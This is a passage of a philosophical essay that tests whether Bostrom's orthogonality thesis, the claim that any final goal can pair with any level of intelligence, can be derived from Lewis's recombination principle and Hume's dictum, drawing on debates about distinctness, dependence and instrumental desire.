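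This seems better than Lewis's 1986 position that there is an upper limit on how many things any possible spacetime can hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls that restriction arguably ad hoc, and notes that it conflicts with the natural thought that, for any number, there could be that many things. Bricker similarly argues in *Plenitude of Possible Structures* (2014) that if Euclidean spaces of up to six dimensions were possible but none of seven, the stopping point would be arbitrary, because the mathematics works just as well for every finite number of dimensions. He reports that by 1991 Lewis was willing to do without an upper limit. But Bricker's alternative rests partly on the claim that the cardinal numbers fix a maximum size for reality as a whole, and he admits that he does not know how to defend the truth of that claim.

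Philosophers who reject Lewis's concrete worlds need some limit too. Russell and Hawthorne compare two ways of saying that there are no gaps in what is possible. One is that any pattern of fundamental properties and relations could occur, and the other is Lewis's idea that duplicates can be recombined. They prove that natural ways of making these two ideas precise are inconsistent with each other, whatever possible worlds are.

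In *A Purely Recombinatorial Puzzle*, Fritz derives a contradiction without using sets or numbers. Suppose there could be angels, and that any number of them could occupy the same place. Whatever angels there are, it seems that there could be all of those and one more. It also seems that all the angels there could possibly be could exist together. But if they did, there could not be one more. Limiting the size of spacetime doesn't remove the contradiction, because more angels don't need more room. The puzzle shows how easily the general idea of recombination leads to contradiction, though Lewis's own principle may avoid it, since it guarantees coexistence only for things in different places.

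These contradictions do little to threaten the possibility of a genius who cares only about sand. They come from combining all the worlds, or all possible things of some kind, while the argument for free pairing combines only one goal with one capacity. When at least one of two things has infinitely many parts, the two together have no more parts than the larger has alone, so a cap on infinite numbers will hardly ever allow two things separately but forbid them together. A goal too complicated for any possible spacetime is not a counterexample, because the argument covers only goals that occur in some world.

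### Whether the proviso explains "more or less"

Bostrom says "more or less" partly because a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, which would need a lot of memory. If he is right, free pairing is not strictly true, because it allows no exceptions, and so one of the premises of the argument from recombination must be false. A defender of the argument will hope that the false premise is (3), which says that the proviso is met. The exceptions would then be cases where there was not enough room, which Lewis's proviso already allows for.

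Suppose that a machine's final goal is to bring about the best outcome it can out of ten, according to a fixed ranking with no ties. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible rankings. A store of n bits has 2^n states, so it takes at least 22 bits (4,194,304 states) to give every ranking its own state, as 21 bits provide only 2,097,152. If the machine's ranking depends only on the state of an 8-bit store, which has 256 states, machines of this design can have at most 256 of the rankings, or about 0.007 per cent of them.

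The calculation does not rule out any particular ranking, because an engineer could build a chosen ranking into the wiring instead of the 8-bit store. The wiring would then serve as extra memory. A goal can also cover many outcomes without needing much memory. The goal of having as much sand counted as possible ranks infinitely many outcomes, but a short rule generates the whole ranking. The memory limit matters for goals that no short rule captures.

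Suppose first that the trouble is only one of size, as the defender thinks. Then we can solve it by adding a separate 22-bit store for the ranking and leaving the machine's 8-bit planning store as it is. The resulting 30-bit machine can have any of the 3,628,800 rankings, but it plans no better than before because its planning still uses only eight bits. Lewis's proviso excludes a combination only when it fits into no possible spacetime, and some possible spacetime surely has room for another 22 bits. In that case, the complex goal and the low capacity can go together, and Bostrom did not need to make an exception.

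The exception is genuine only if we cannot add what the goal needs without changing the capacity. Perhaps memory is part of what makes an agent intelligent. A planner with more memory can compare more plans, and it may plan with the same memory that holds its ranking. An agent with enough memory for the complex goal would then no longer be at the low level of capacity. On this reading, the memory belongs to both the goal and the capacity, so premise (2), that the two are distinct, fails.

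Memory alone is weak support for this reading, because a store full of rankings is not available for planning. Bostrom's next qualification supports it better. He says that an agent may not count as having a set of motivations unless they are integrated with its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A ranking that the machine stores but never consults is not one of its goals. To act on the ranking, the machine has to distinguish the ten outcomes, which already takes four bits, and predict which one an action is likely to produce. Prediction is part of intelligence in Bostrom's sense, and adding a store of any size does not remove the need for it.

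So the proviso does not account for "more or less". An exception caused only by lack of room disappears when we add more room, which we can always do. Any exception that remains is evidence that a goal and a capacity can overlap, and recombination does not apply to things that overlap.

The overlap might be fairly harmless to the thesis itself. A complex goal may require a certain amount of capacity even if no amount of capacity requires a complex goal, just as Berlin requires Kreuzberg but Kreuzberg does not require the rest of Berlin. The memory limit therefore does not rule out the brilliant sand-counter. But we could not use recombination to infer that she is possible, at least until someone had separated out the part of her capacity that her goal does not share.

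### How much the qualifications matter

Bostrom says that his qualifications should not obscure the main idea, but Cannon (2014), in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, thinks that they "defeat the basic point". Cannon notes that Bostrom called them "weak" constraints in his 2012 paper and dropped the word "weak" in *Superintelligence*, but still insisted that they leave the point intact. Cannon objects that vast ranges of goals cannot be combined with vast ranges of intelligence, because agents at those levels of intelligence could not comprehend the goals.

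Cannon's *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (2015) offers a weaker replacement. A simple intelligence can have only simple goals, and the range of possible goals widens as intelligence becomes more complex, though a complex intelligence may not be capable of every simple goal. Cannon says that human intelligence is more complex than a butterfly's, but our anatomy may make us incapable of some of the goals that suit a butterfly.

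If we simply count goals, Cannon is right, and not only about simple minds. There are infinitely many possible goals, but agents of any one design with a finite memory can have only finitely many of them. So nearly all goals are unavailable to agents of that design, however intelligent they are.

But counting is probably the wrong test of Bostrom's main idea, which is that great intelligence does not prevent an agent from wanting something trivial. If a goal takes a finite amount of memory, the memory limit excludes only agents with too little memory to hold it, never agents that are too intelligent. Cannon's butterfly would be a better counterexample, because the more complex mind is the one that lacks the goal. However, it concerns minds with human anatomy, and the thesis requires only that some possible agent as intelligent as a human could have the butterfly's goal.

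If the qualifications are genuine, free pairing must be weakened to the claim that every final goal is compatible with every level of reasoning capacity at least as high as the goal requires. This still allows for a genius whose final goal is to count sand. It also implies that some goals require some capacity, which a Humean can accept only if the goal and the capacity are not wholly distinct.

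## What makes two existences distinct, and the case for the principle

Whether a Humean can fairly deny that a goal and a capacity are distinct depends on what "distinct" means, and philosophers use the word in at least five ways. Two things may be distinct in the sense that they

- are *not identical*;
- *share no parts*;
- are *in different places*;
- are *definable independently*, so that we can explain what each one is without mentioning the other; or
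- are *able to exist apart*, so that each could exist without the other.

Each sense of "distinct" gives a different version of Hume's dictum. We can test a version by taking pairs that almost everyone thinks are necessarily connected and asking whether they count as distinct in that sense. If they do, that version is false.

The sum of Socrates and Plato (the scattered object that consists of the two men) could not exist without Socrates, and neither could the set whose only member is Socrates. Nothing could be red without being coloured. Being red and being coloured are properties, not objects, but philosophers now often apply the dictum to properties too. Daniel Stoljar, for example, in *Distinctions in Distinction* (2008), states it as the claim that there are no necessary connections between distinct properties.

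| Sense of "distinct" | The sum and Socrates | The set and Socrates | Being red and being coloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not identical | distinct | distinct | distinct |
| Sharing no parts | not distinct | distinct | disputed |
| In different places | not distinct | disputed | not distinct |
| Definable independently | not distinct | not distinct | not distinct |
| Able to exist apart | not distinct | not distinct | not distinct |

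If "distinct" means only "not identical", each of the three "distinct" entries in the table is a counterexample to the dictum. Zangwill (2018), in *Brutalist Non-naturalism and Hume's Principle*, compares looking for further counterexamples to being a child in a sweet shop. He wants to reject the dictum because he thinks moral facts are distinct from natural facts and yet necessarily connected to them.

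Requiring that distinct things share no parts excludes the sum but not the set, because Socrates is a member of the set, and on the usual view a member is not a part. We could add that distinct things must not be members of each other, but this looks ad hoc. Zangwill also denies that being coloured is a part of being red. If it were, we should be able to add something else to being coloured to get being red, and it is hard to say what that could be except redness itself.

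Zangwill's example of a statue and its clay is less convincing. He argues that the statue must consist of some matter or other, but that the clay is not a part of the statue. But two things can share parts even if neither is a part of the other, and the statue and the clay share the same grains. So they are not distinct in this sense, and the dictum does not apply to them.

Lewis was confident that things can coexist if they occupy different positions, but he did not think that being in the same place makes things identical. *Against Strong Pluralism* counts him among the philosophers who hold that two objects can temporarily consist of the same matter, as when a sculptor makes a statue from an old lump and later squashes the statue. The table marks sets as disputed because some philosophers think a set is where its members are, while others think sets are nowhere. The main trouble with this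 sense is that it leaves out too much, such as a kettle's colour and temperature, which are in the same place but can vary independently.

Independent definition gives the right result for all three pairs, as long as we define things rather than words. People could explain what they meant by "water" long before anyone had heard of hydrogen. But water is H₂O, so a full account of what water *is* has to mention hydrogen. If it didn't, water and hydrogen would count as distinct, and the necessary connection between them, which we know only from experience, would be another counterexample.

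### The dilemma

Defining distinctness as the ability to exist apart also gives the right result for every pair, but only because it makes part of the dictum trivial. The claim that distinct things can exist without each other then means only that things that can exist apart can exist apart.

If "distinct" means "able to exist apart", the argument cannot settle the case of the imagined agents who must want to survive once their reasoning capacity passes a certain level. The argument has to show that the capacity could exist without the desire. But we would already have to know that to call the two distinct, so premise (2) would assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

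Even if two properties can exist apart, it doesn't follow that they can exist together. A tomato can be red all over and a lime can be green all over, but nothing can be both colors all over at once. Similarly, genius and love of sand might each occur without the other even though no agent could have both. We could redefine "distinct" as "able to exist apart and together", but premise (2) would then be almost the same claim as the conclusion.

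On the other hand, if "distinct" means "not identical", premise (2) is easy to accept, since wanting sand counted is obviously not the same as being good at planning. But then premise (1), that distinct existences can be freely recombined, is false. The argument may seem stronger than it is because we read "distinct" as "not identical" in premise (2) but in a more demanding sense in premise (1).

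Zangwill complains that defenders of the dictum avoid this problem by stretching the phrase "wholly distinct". They first exempt wholes and parts, then sets, statues, and red things as counterexamples come up. He finds that philosophers who discuss the dictum disagree about which relations to exempt, and that their lists have no clear rationale.

Han (2012), in *Hume's Principle for Humeans*, raises a similar problem from a more sympathetic position. He asks what entitles a Humean to accept a necessary connection between a set and its member but reject one between a cause and its effect. The Humean could consistently just list the exceptions, but would have no answer if someone who believes in necessary connections between causes and effects asked why those connections are not on the list.

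If we state the dictum in terms of duplicates, we can't reliably tell which things are distinct and which overlap by checking for necessary connections between them. Bricker, who states it that way, finds a difficulty for a similar approach in *Composition as a Kind of Identity* (2018), where he asks whether "reverse engineering" the dictum could explain the sense in which a whole is the same as its parts. For example, no world has a duplicate of Berlin without a duplicate of the replica of Kreuzberg on another planet, yet Berlin and the replica are entirely distinct.

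### Whether there is a middle sense

Han looks for a principle that would explain the exceptions. One candidate is that two things are necessarily connected when perceiving one includes perceiving the other, as when we see a whole and must also see some of its parts. A white cup is a counterexample, because seeing it includes seeing its whiteness, but the same cup could have been black.

Another candidate is dependence. Many philosophers say that a set depends on its members for its existence, but not in the way an effect depends on its cause. Han replies that if we cannot explain this kind of dependence any further, we have only restated the list. Kit Fine explains it by appeal to essences. For example, the essence of a set that contains Socrates includes having him as a member. But Han thinks that a Humean cannot accept essences of this kind. Lewis, for example, hoped to describe the whole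 world as an arrangement of local qualities in spacetime.

Han's own proposal relies on a thing's "identity", the features that make it the particular thing it is. Two things are *alienated* if no relation between them belongs to the identity of either, and alienated things have no necessary connections. The set containing only Socrates and the set containing only Plato differ in their members, so it is hard to say what makes the first set the one it is without mentioning Socrates. An effect seems different, because we can conceive of a burn by its own features without mentioning the fire that caused it.

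This is close to the idea of independent definition, and it avoids triviality. If a thing's identity includes a relation to something else, it cannot exist without that other thing. But the converse is a substantive claim, because two things might be alienated and still be necessarily connected. Wang (2016), in *Fundamentality And Modal Freedom*, questions a similar step. She argues that even if an entity depends on nothing else for its existence or its essence, it does not so easily follow that it can vary freely.

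Some of Zangwill's other examples test the step. Being water necessitates not being copper, though we can explain what water is without mentioning copper. A Humean could reply by restricting the dictum to positive properties. The example of red and green is harder to answer this way, because both are positive and each seems definable without the other.

Caulton has a good answer to the problem about colours. He treats colour as one variable that takes one value at a time for each object, instead of treating red and green as two items that ought to combine. The dictum then requires only that different variables vary freely. Suppose there are two cups, three possible colours and four possible temperatures. Each cup can have any of 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, so there are 12 × 12 = 144 possibilities for the pair. No cup is both red and green in any of them, but a cup's colour doesn't restrict its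 temperature or the state of the other cup.

The more serious difficulty is how we can know what belongs to a thing's identity. Han describes the relevant features as ones without which the thing would not be the same. If he means only that the thing could not exist without them, alienation is hardly different from the ability to exist apart, and the dilemma returns. He must mean something more, since Socrates could not exist without belonging to the set whose only member is Socrates (if sets exist), but belonging to it is not part of what makes him Socrates. Fine's essences would explain the difference, but Han has given them up.

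Philosophers can also disagree about particular cases. Some think that properties have their causal powers essentially, and therefore that a property's identity includes its relations to what it causes. Han can reply that this conflicts with how we ordinarily conceive of causes and effects, but his opponents may think our ordinary conception is wrong.

Independent definition still seems the most promising sense of "distinct" for the argument about goals. It makes premise (2) a claim about what goals and capacities are, which we might be able to assess before we know which pairings are possible. But premise (2) is then no longer obvious, and premise (1) needs a defence.

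### Instrumental desires as a test case

Mental states can overlap in ways that are not obvious to the person who has them. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, discusses Jane, who wants to exercise because she wants to stay healthy and believes exercise is a means to health. Her desire to exercise is instrumental, and for simplicity we can suppose she wants health for its own sake.

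The philosopher Michael Smith holds that an instrumental desire is "nothing over and above" the desire and the means-end belief that explain it. On this view, if Jane desires health and believes that exercise is a means to it, and these two states are suitably related, her desire to exercise is not a third state. Cox contrasts this constitutive hypothesis with a causal one, on which the desire for health and the belief produce the desire to exercise as a further state.

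On both hypotheses, Jane's desire to exercise is not identical to her desire for health, because she could want health and never think of exercising. But the two desires are wholly distinct only on the causal hypothesis. On the constitutive hypothesis, the desire for health is part of the desire to exercise, much as Kreuzberg is part of Berlin.

A familiar argument for the constitutive hypothesis starts from a necessary connection. If Jane wants health, believes that exercise is a means to it and is fully rational, then she must want to exercise. The best explanation of this connection is supposedly that her desire to exercise just consists in her desire for health, her belief about exercise and her rationality.

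Cox objects that "fully rational" is ambiguous. It might mean that Jane conforms to every requirement of rationality. The connection between her being fully rational and her wanting to exercise is then necessary, but only because wanting to exercise is part of her conformity. Similarly, nobody can fully obey the law without paying their taxes, because paying taxes is part of obeying the law. This does not show that obeying the law is part of paying taxes.

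Alternatively, "fully rational" might mean that Jane is disposed to conform and that nothing interferes. But then it is not metaphysically necessary that she wants to exercise, because at most the laws of nature ensure that such a disposition takes effect. So the argument fails on either reading.

Cox thinks there is a better argument for the constitutive hypothesis in how instrumental desires come and go. He says an instrumental desire disappears when the person loses either the desire or the belief behind it. If it were a separate state, we would expect it sometimes to outlast its causes, and Cox says nobody has observed such "stray" instrumental desires. He gives less weight to two other considerations. The hypothesis requires fewer separate states, and it avoids a redundancy, since a rational person who wants health and believes exercise promotes it is already disposed to act as if she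 wanted to exercise.

This last point is not decisive. Cox notes that a separate effect can depend on its cause from moment to moment, as a light goes off when someone turns off the switch. People also seem to keep wanting to save money long after they have lost any purpose for it, though a defender of Smith can call this a new final desire. Cox concludes that the constitutive hypothesis is the better explanation, but that the question is empirical and the answer probably contingent.

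If he is right about the method, we can investigate whether mental states are distinct without first deciding which of them could exist apart. We can ask how many states there are, what each does, and what happens to one when another goes away. This lets us support or reject premise (2) of the argument about goals without assuming the conclusion.

If the constitutive hypothesis is true, recombination does not allow us to keep Jane's instrumental desire and remove her belief about exercise. This does not threaten free pairing, which covers only *final* goals. But the restriction matters, because an argument from recombination that also covered instrumental desires would treat them as independent of beliefs that partly constitute them.

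The contingency also helps the defender of free pairing. Even if human instrumental desires consist of other states, another possible mind might store its instrumental desires separately. So evidence that two states overlap in us would not show that the corresponding states overlap in every possible agent. To show that, we would also need to know that a state cannot be of the first kind without overlapping with a state of the second.

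An older dispute about our beliefs about our own mental states has the same form. As *Introspection and Distinctness* recounts, David Armstrong argued that these beliefs can be wrong because they are distinct from the states themselves. Sydney Shoemaker argued against Armstrong's theory on the ground that the beliefs and the states are not distinct. Appealing to the dictum would not have settled the dispute, because they disagreed about whether it applied.

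### Reasons for believing the dictum

Hume argued for the dictum on the grounds that we can conceive of distinct things separately. This argument relies on conceivability, and it may not support a substantive version of the dictum. In the *Treatise*, Hume treats being different, being distinguishable and being separable in thought as going together. If calling two things distinct means that we can separate them in thought, and whatever we can separate in thought can exist apart, then we come close to defining distinct things as those that can exist apart.

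Hume discusses an awkward case, the colour and shape of a white marble globe. We can tell the colour from the shape by comparing the globe with other objects, but he denies that we can separate them in thought. *Type Distinctions of Reason and Hume’s Separability Principle* reports that several commentators took such cases to be counterexamples to his principle or limits on its scope, but it finds later replies to the objection convincing.

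Once we exclude all the necessary connections that people accept, it is less clear what a modern Humean could still call obvious in the dictum. Zangwill reports Jessica Wilson's view that even the weakened dictum has no intuitive support, and he agrees that the principle is unmotivated. He thinks people who accept it are suspicious of necessity in general and tolerate only the most trivial kinds. This may be true of some Humeans, but it does not show that their suspicion is mistaken.

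Lewis, by contrast, thought that the denial of necessary connections "gives us our best handle" on what possibilities there are. If the principle yields the possibilities we already believe in, such as a dragon beside a unicorn, and helps us work out others, its success is a reason to accept it. On this approach, the principle doesn't need to seem obvious, just as a good scientific theory doesn't.

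Cameron thinks that the appeal to success is circular. His argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Recombination is true only if intrinsic properties never require the existence of anything outside the things that have them. If some object were intrinsically related to a separate object, no duplicate of it could exist alone.
2. So we are justified in believing recombination only if we are justified in accepting an account of "intrinsic" that rules out such properties.
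3. To check such an account, we need to know which properties a thing could have if it existed alone.
4. According to Lewis, we mostly know what is possible by relying, perhaps tacitly, on recombination.

Each doctrine therefore needs the other's support before it can give any. Cameron's complaint is about the lack of a reason to believe the principle, not about circular definitions. People know that two words mean the same without knowing a definition of synonymy, and they may likewise understand "intrinsic" without a definition, but understanding a principle does not give them a reason to believe it.

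He anticipates the reply that recombination is too basic to need a justification. He says that Hume's denial of necessary connections may be basic, but that "duplicate" is a technical term, and we need a reason to think a principle about duplicates expresses what Hume had in mind. He also doesn't think the principle's usefulness settles the matter. Lewis wanted to analyse possibility as truth in some world, and this works only if recombination does not produce impossible worlds. To check that it doesn't, we must already know whether things can exist alone.

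Segal's proposal to take duplicates as understood does not answer this charge, because it helps us state the principle but not justify it. A better reply is to justify the principle the way people justify general principles elsewhere. We start with judgements about particular cases, such as that a head could exist without a body, and look for a principle and an account of "intrinsic" that together fit those judgements. Neither the principle nor the account has to be justified before the other, because the judgements support both.

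Cameron would say that our ordinary judgements do not tell us whether anything could exist entirely alone. That seems right, and it makes his charge strong against Lonely Duplicate. The charge is weaker against the claim that, for any two distinct things, a duplicate of one could exist without a duplicate of the other. The argument about goals needs no stronger claim about separation than this. But our confident judgements are mostly about separate bodies, such as heads and dragons, and they give us much less reason to extend the principle to the features of a single mind.

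Caulton defends the dictum by citing three benefits it brings to the interpretation of physics, without relying on ordinary judgements about dragons. First, it gives a theory a wide range of possible states, including states that the theory's laws forbid, so we can understand what the world would be like if those laws were false. Second, it lets us work backwards from a range of possible states to a view about what exists. Third, we can apply it to physical theories in the mathematical form physicists present them in.

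One of his examples, from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, concerns distance. Suppose that A is one metre from B, and B is one metre from C. Then A cannot be five metres from C in ordinary space. If distances between points were basic facts, we would have to add a brute rule to exclude such combinations. Maudlin prefers to treat the lengths of paths through space as basic, because the rule then needs no separate assumption. (The distance from A to C is the length of the shortest path, and the path through B is only two metres long.)

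This advantage is probably the best reason for a Humean to keep the dictum as a working rule, but it does not establish premise (2). When distances fail to vary freely, Maudlin concludes that they are not the basic facts. If some goals could not go with some levels of capacity, someone following the same method would conclude that goals and capacities are not independent variables, and would look for the more basic facts that explain the restriction. So using the method means accepting that goals and capacities may turn out not to be independent.

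The dictum therefore has some support as a guide to what is possible for separate bodies and for the basic quantities of physics, but not enough to outweigh a good specific argument that some goal and some capacity are connected. Such an argument could succeed by showing either that the goal and the capacity overlap, which would leave the dictum intact, or that they are an exception to it.

### Applying the five senses to goals and capacities

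A final goal is not identical to a level of reasoning capacity, but that alone doesn't show that any goal can be paired with any level of capacity. Whether the two share parts is harder to settle. If one component of a machine stores its ranking of outcomes and another compares plans, the two components share no parts, and we can apply recombination to them directly. But we would still have to show that the goal belongs only to the first component and the capacity only to the second.

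Whether a goal and a capacity are in different places also depends on how the agent is built. Components in different parts of a head are distinct in this sense, while a goal and a capacity that are both spread over the whole brain are not. Lewis's principle about things in different positions would then give us no reason to think that the two can recombine. They could still be independent, as a kettle's colour and temperature are even though they are in the same place.

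If "distinct" means "definable independently", then wanting sand counted and being skilled at prediction and planning are distinct only if each can be defined without mentioning the other. A functional definition, which identifies a mental state by its typical causes and effects, might make this impossible. We also have to ask whether this particular goal can be defined without mentioning a particular level of capacity, and vice versa. Perhaps nothing has a goal unless it can reason a little, but it doesn't follow that a definition of wanting sand counted has to mention any upper limit on how well the agent can reason.

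The argument was supposed to tell us whether a great reasoning capacity can exist apart from the goals that usually accompany it. To use recombination to find out, we need a reason to call the capacity and those goals distinct that doesn't already assume they can exist apart. That reason has to come from an account of what goals and capacities are.

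## Goals and capacities as two features of one agent

Lewis's principle allows a duplicate of a dragon to exist beside a duplicate of a unicorn. But a goal and a level of reasoning capacity belong to one agent, as a colour and a shape belong to one ball, so they can't exist side by side as two animals can. It is hard to say in what sense a ball's colour and shape are two things.

Hume's globe of white marble raises the same problem. He writes that we see "a white colour dispos'd in a certain form" and cannot separate the colour from the form. We learn to tell them apart only after we have also seen a globe of black marble and a cube of white marble. With practice we can attend to the white globe's shape by thinking of its likeness to the black globe, and to its colour by thinking of its likeness to the white cube. Hume calls this a "distinction of reason". He says that anyone who asks us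 to consider the shape without thinking of a colour "desires an impossibility".

In *Hume, Distinctions of Reason, and Differential Resemblance*, Baxter (2011) argues that Hume's principles lead to a contradiction. They imply that things we cannot separate are identical, so the globe's colour and its shape are each identical to the globe. The white globe is like the white cube in colour and unlike it in shape. If its colour and its shape are both just the globe, then it is like and unlike the cube in the same respect.

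Baxter agrees with Hume that the colour and the shape are not separate things. He thinks we may need new concepts to describe how a simple thing can be complex in this way. Whatever the solution, nobody doubts that marble cubes can be black.

### Existing apart and varying freely

Two features can *exist apart* if each could occur without any version of the other. They *vary freely* if every version of one could occur with every version of the other. If we grant Hume that a visible thing with a shape must have some colour, the globe's colour and shape cannot exist apart. But they vary freely, since any shape could come in any colour.

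Other inseparable features cannot vary independently. Baxter traces the distinction of reason back to Aristotle, who remarked that a steep ascent and a steep descent are the same thing, although their definitions differ. No one can make a road steeper to climb without making it steeper to descend. So even if we knew that goals and capacities were inseparable, we would still have to find out whether they can vary independently, as colour and shape can, or cannot, like the ascent and descent of a slope.

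Hume's method of distinguishing features does not show that every combination of them is possible. To distinguish a white globe's colour from its shape, we compare it with a black globe and a white cube, but we don't need a black cube. Suppose there are two levels of intelligence, low and high, and two goals, survival and having sand counted, and that only high intelligence with the sand goal is impossible. Take a creature of low intelligence that wants to survive. We can still distinguish its goal from its intelligence in Hume's way, by comparing it with a creature of low intelligence that wants sand counted and a highly intelligent one that wants to survive.

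The difference between existing apart and varying freely corresponds to one between two kinds of dependence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Dependence*, Tahko and Lowe say that one thing depends "rigidly" on another if it could not exist without that very thing, and "generically" on things of some kind if it could not exist without at least one of them. Galton (2016), in *On Generically Dependent Entities*, calls the rigid kind "specific", a clearer word. A particular smile depends specifically on a particular face, because nobody else could have worn that smile. A queue depends only generically on the people in it, since it can last all day while everyone in it changes.

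We can adapt these definitions to features of agents. Let Gx mean that x has a certain goal, and let Cᵢx mean that x is at level i of reasoning capacity, for each i from 1 to n. The symbol □ means "necessarily".

- The goal depends *specifically* on level 5 if □∀x(Gx → C₅x), so that whoever has the goal must be at level 5.
- The goal depends *generically* on capacity if □∀x(Gx → (C₁x ∨ C₂x ∨ … ∨ Cₙx)), so that whoever has the goal must be at some level or other.

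Specific dependence of this kind rules out free pairing if there is more than one level. Generic dependence allows it, because a goal that requires some level or other might be compatible with any level.

There are also intermediate cases, in which a need is generic but demanding. Galton observes that a man does not need any particular atoms, but at any time he needs a portion of matter with a very specific form and composition. Similarly, if there were 100 levels of cognitive capacity and a complicated goal needed at least level 40, the goal would not depend specifically on any one level, but it could not be paired with any of the 39 lowest levels.

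So free pairing does not require that goals and capacities can exist apart. Even if having a goal requires some ability to reason, and reasoning requires having some goal, every goal might still be compatible with every level of capacity. Arguing that reasoning is impossible without goals therefore does not refute the orthogonality thesis. An opponent would have to show that certain levels of reasoning require or exclude certain goals.

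This only partly helps someone defending the argument from recombination. We are confident that any colour can go with any shape because we know what colours and shapes are and have seen many combinations of them. We did not infer it from the denial of necessary connections between distinct existences, since colour and shape don't seem to be distinct existences in Hume's sense. If goals and capacities are related in the same way, they may well pair freely, but Lewis's principle gives us no reason to believe that they do. To use the principle, we have to find something about agents that it does apply to, and the candidates are an agent's parts, its properties and the particles that compose it.

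### Recombining an agent's parts

Suppose that a theorem-proving machine consists of a store, which holds its goal, and an excellent planner, which works out how to achieve whatever goal is in the store. A sand-counting machine also has a store and a planner, but its planner is poor. The four components have no parts in common. By Lewis's principle, some world contains a duplicate of the sand-counter's store connected to a duplicate of the theorem-prover's planner.

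But even the version of the principle that covers arrangements guarantees only how the new machine is built. Suppose each store holds one of two patterns, 01 or 10. The brilliant planner proves theorems when its store holds 01 and counts sand when it holds 10, while the poor planner uses the opposite code. If the brilliant machine proves theorems and the poor one counts sand, both stores hold 01. The two stores could be exact duplicates, in which case exchanging them would change nothing, and the brilliant machine would go on proving theorems. The sand-counter's goal depended on both the pattern in its store and what its planner did with that pattern.

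An engineer can give the brilliant machine the goal of counting sand by putting 10 into its store, but only because 10 already directs its planner towards that goal. If no pattern directed the planner that way, no exchange of stores would give the machine the goal. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that for any level of capacity and any goal, there could be a planner at that level that some store would direct towards that goal.

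There is a good case for this premise when the goal is counting sand. A planner that is good at prediction in general should be able to predict how much sand would get counted under each plan. A simple device could then pick the plan with the highest figure. This argument is probably more persuasive than the one from recombination, but it is a version of Bostrom's point that a search for the best means can serve any end. Lewis's principle adds only that the device and the planner could be connected, which few people would dispute.

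The exchange also assumes that the goal and the capacity are in different parts of the agent. In some agents, the same nerve cells might carry both, or the same weights in an artificial neural network, which are the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs. Such an agent has no separate component to exchange, because removing whatever carries the goal would also damage the capacity.

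This does not rule out that the goal could have been different. A sculptor can carve a white globe into a white cube without replacing a "shape part", and changing a network's weights might likewise alter what it pursues while leaving it just as good at planning. Whether this is so for a given brain or network is an empirical question. Lewis's principle does not answer it, because the principle applies only to things that do not overlap.

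Overlap in actual agents need not extend to all possible ones, so a defender could ignore brains and consider only machines with a separate goal store and planner. She would have to assume that every level of capacity can occur in such a machine, and that a planner stays at the same level when its goal store changes. The second assumption is not trivial, because a planner might be excellent at finding proofs but poor at tasks on a beach, and it is not obvious how capable it is apart from any goal.

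However, she does not need to keep the original planner. Hume points out in a note that blue resembles green more than it resembles scarlet, though all three are simple and blue and green have no ingredient in common. Similarly, two agents might be equally capable without sharing any component. A duplicate of the theorem-prover's planner would produce a brilliant sand-counter, but so would a quite different planner that was equally good.

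### Recombining properties

We might avoid these difficulties about components by recombining the properties themselves, such as being highly intelligent and wanting sand counted. Lewis recombined properties in "Ramseyan Humility", published in 2009, after his death. He says there that the force of the principle "depends on what we take the distinct elements to be" (quoted in Curtis 2016, *Lewisian quidditism, humility, and diffidence*), and he takes them to include "abstract parts—specifically, the fundamental properties".

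Russell and Hawthorne give a simple example with two marbles, Mary and Marvin, and two properties, being red and being circular. Each marble either has or lacks each property, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns, or ten if we don't care which marble is which. If every pattern is possible, there could be a marble that is both red and circular. If we replace "red" with "highly intelligent" and "circular" with "wanting sand counted", and every pattern is still possible, there could be something highly intelligent that wants sand counted. We could conclude this without building a planner.

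We cannot apply this reasoning to just any properties. Sider (2005) notes in *Another Look at Armstrong's Combinatorialism* that if we could, some things would be taller than themselves, and others would be both red and not red. This is why Lewis mentions only *fundamental* properties, the basic ones, such as mass and charge, that account for everything else. Even these may not vary freely. Russell and Hawthorne report Jennifer Wang's objection that nothing can have a mass of both one kilogram and two kilograms.

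David Armstrong restricted recombination in a similar way in *A Combinatorial Theory of Possibility* (1989). He held that the possibilities are all the recombinations of the universals in the actual world. A universal is a property that many things can literally share. In his review of the book, *Critical Notice* (1992), Lewis considers three things Armstrong can say about properties that seem to exclude each other.

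1. At least one of the properties is not a genuine universal.
2. Both are genuine universals, but they are not wholly distinct, because they are built from some of the same simpler universals.
3. The exclusion is only a law of nature, and in some possible world a thing has both properties.

Suppose somebody claims that a highly intelligent agent cannot have counting sand as a final goal. A defender of free pairing would want to choose option 3. Lewis says that if unit positive and negative charge are both simple, then on Armstrong's theory a single particle could have both, whatever the laws of nature are. If intelligence and the goal were simple universals, a highly intelligent agent with that goal would be possible for the same reason. But we have to accept option 3 only if we have ruled out the other two, and both are plausible here.

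According to Lewis, a genuine universal must be "quite specific", because otherwise it would be hard to believe that all its instances have some one thing in common. High intelligence does not look specific enough. A brilliant brain and a brilliant computer might have very little in common physically, and the same goes for two agents that both want sand counted. (The reason may be that we define such states by what they do and not by what they consist of.)

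We could replace these broad properties with specific ones, such as the exact physical structure that makes one machine intelligent and the exact structure that gives another its goal. But then option 2 becomes a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Problems for Combinatorialism* explains it with water and hydronium. A water molecule has two hydrogen atoms and a hydronium ion has three, so if we could recombine freely at this level, the matter of a water molecule could be hydronium without gaining an atom, which is impossible. Armstrong therefore allows free recombination only among universals that do not overlap, and being water and being hydronium overlap because both involve hydrogen and oxygen.

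The two machines' structures probably overlap in the same sense, since each is likely to contain electrons. Even if the store that holds the goal and the planner that supplies the intelligence have no parts in common, any electrons in them share the property of being an electron. So Armstrong's restriction on properties excludes some cases that Lewis's restriction on parts allows, and applying recombination to properties makes the argument harder.

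Overlap of this kind does not show that a combination is impossible. Armstrong says that having a mass of five grams consists in having five parts of one gram each, so larger masses contain smaller ones. Sider points out that on this view any two masses overlap, and we can use only one of them at a time to construct a possible world. If we start with one-gram things, a finite collection of them always weighs a whole number of grams, never π grams. If we start with π-gram things, we get one-gram things only as parts of them, and cannot construct every relation in which the two could stand. Yet a one-gram thing and a π-gram thing can surely stand in such relations.

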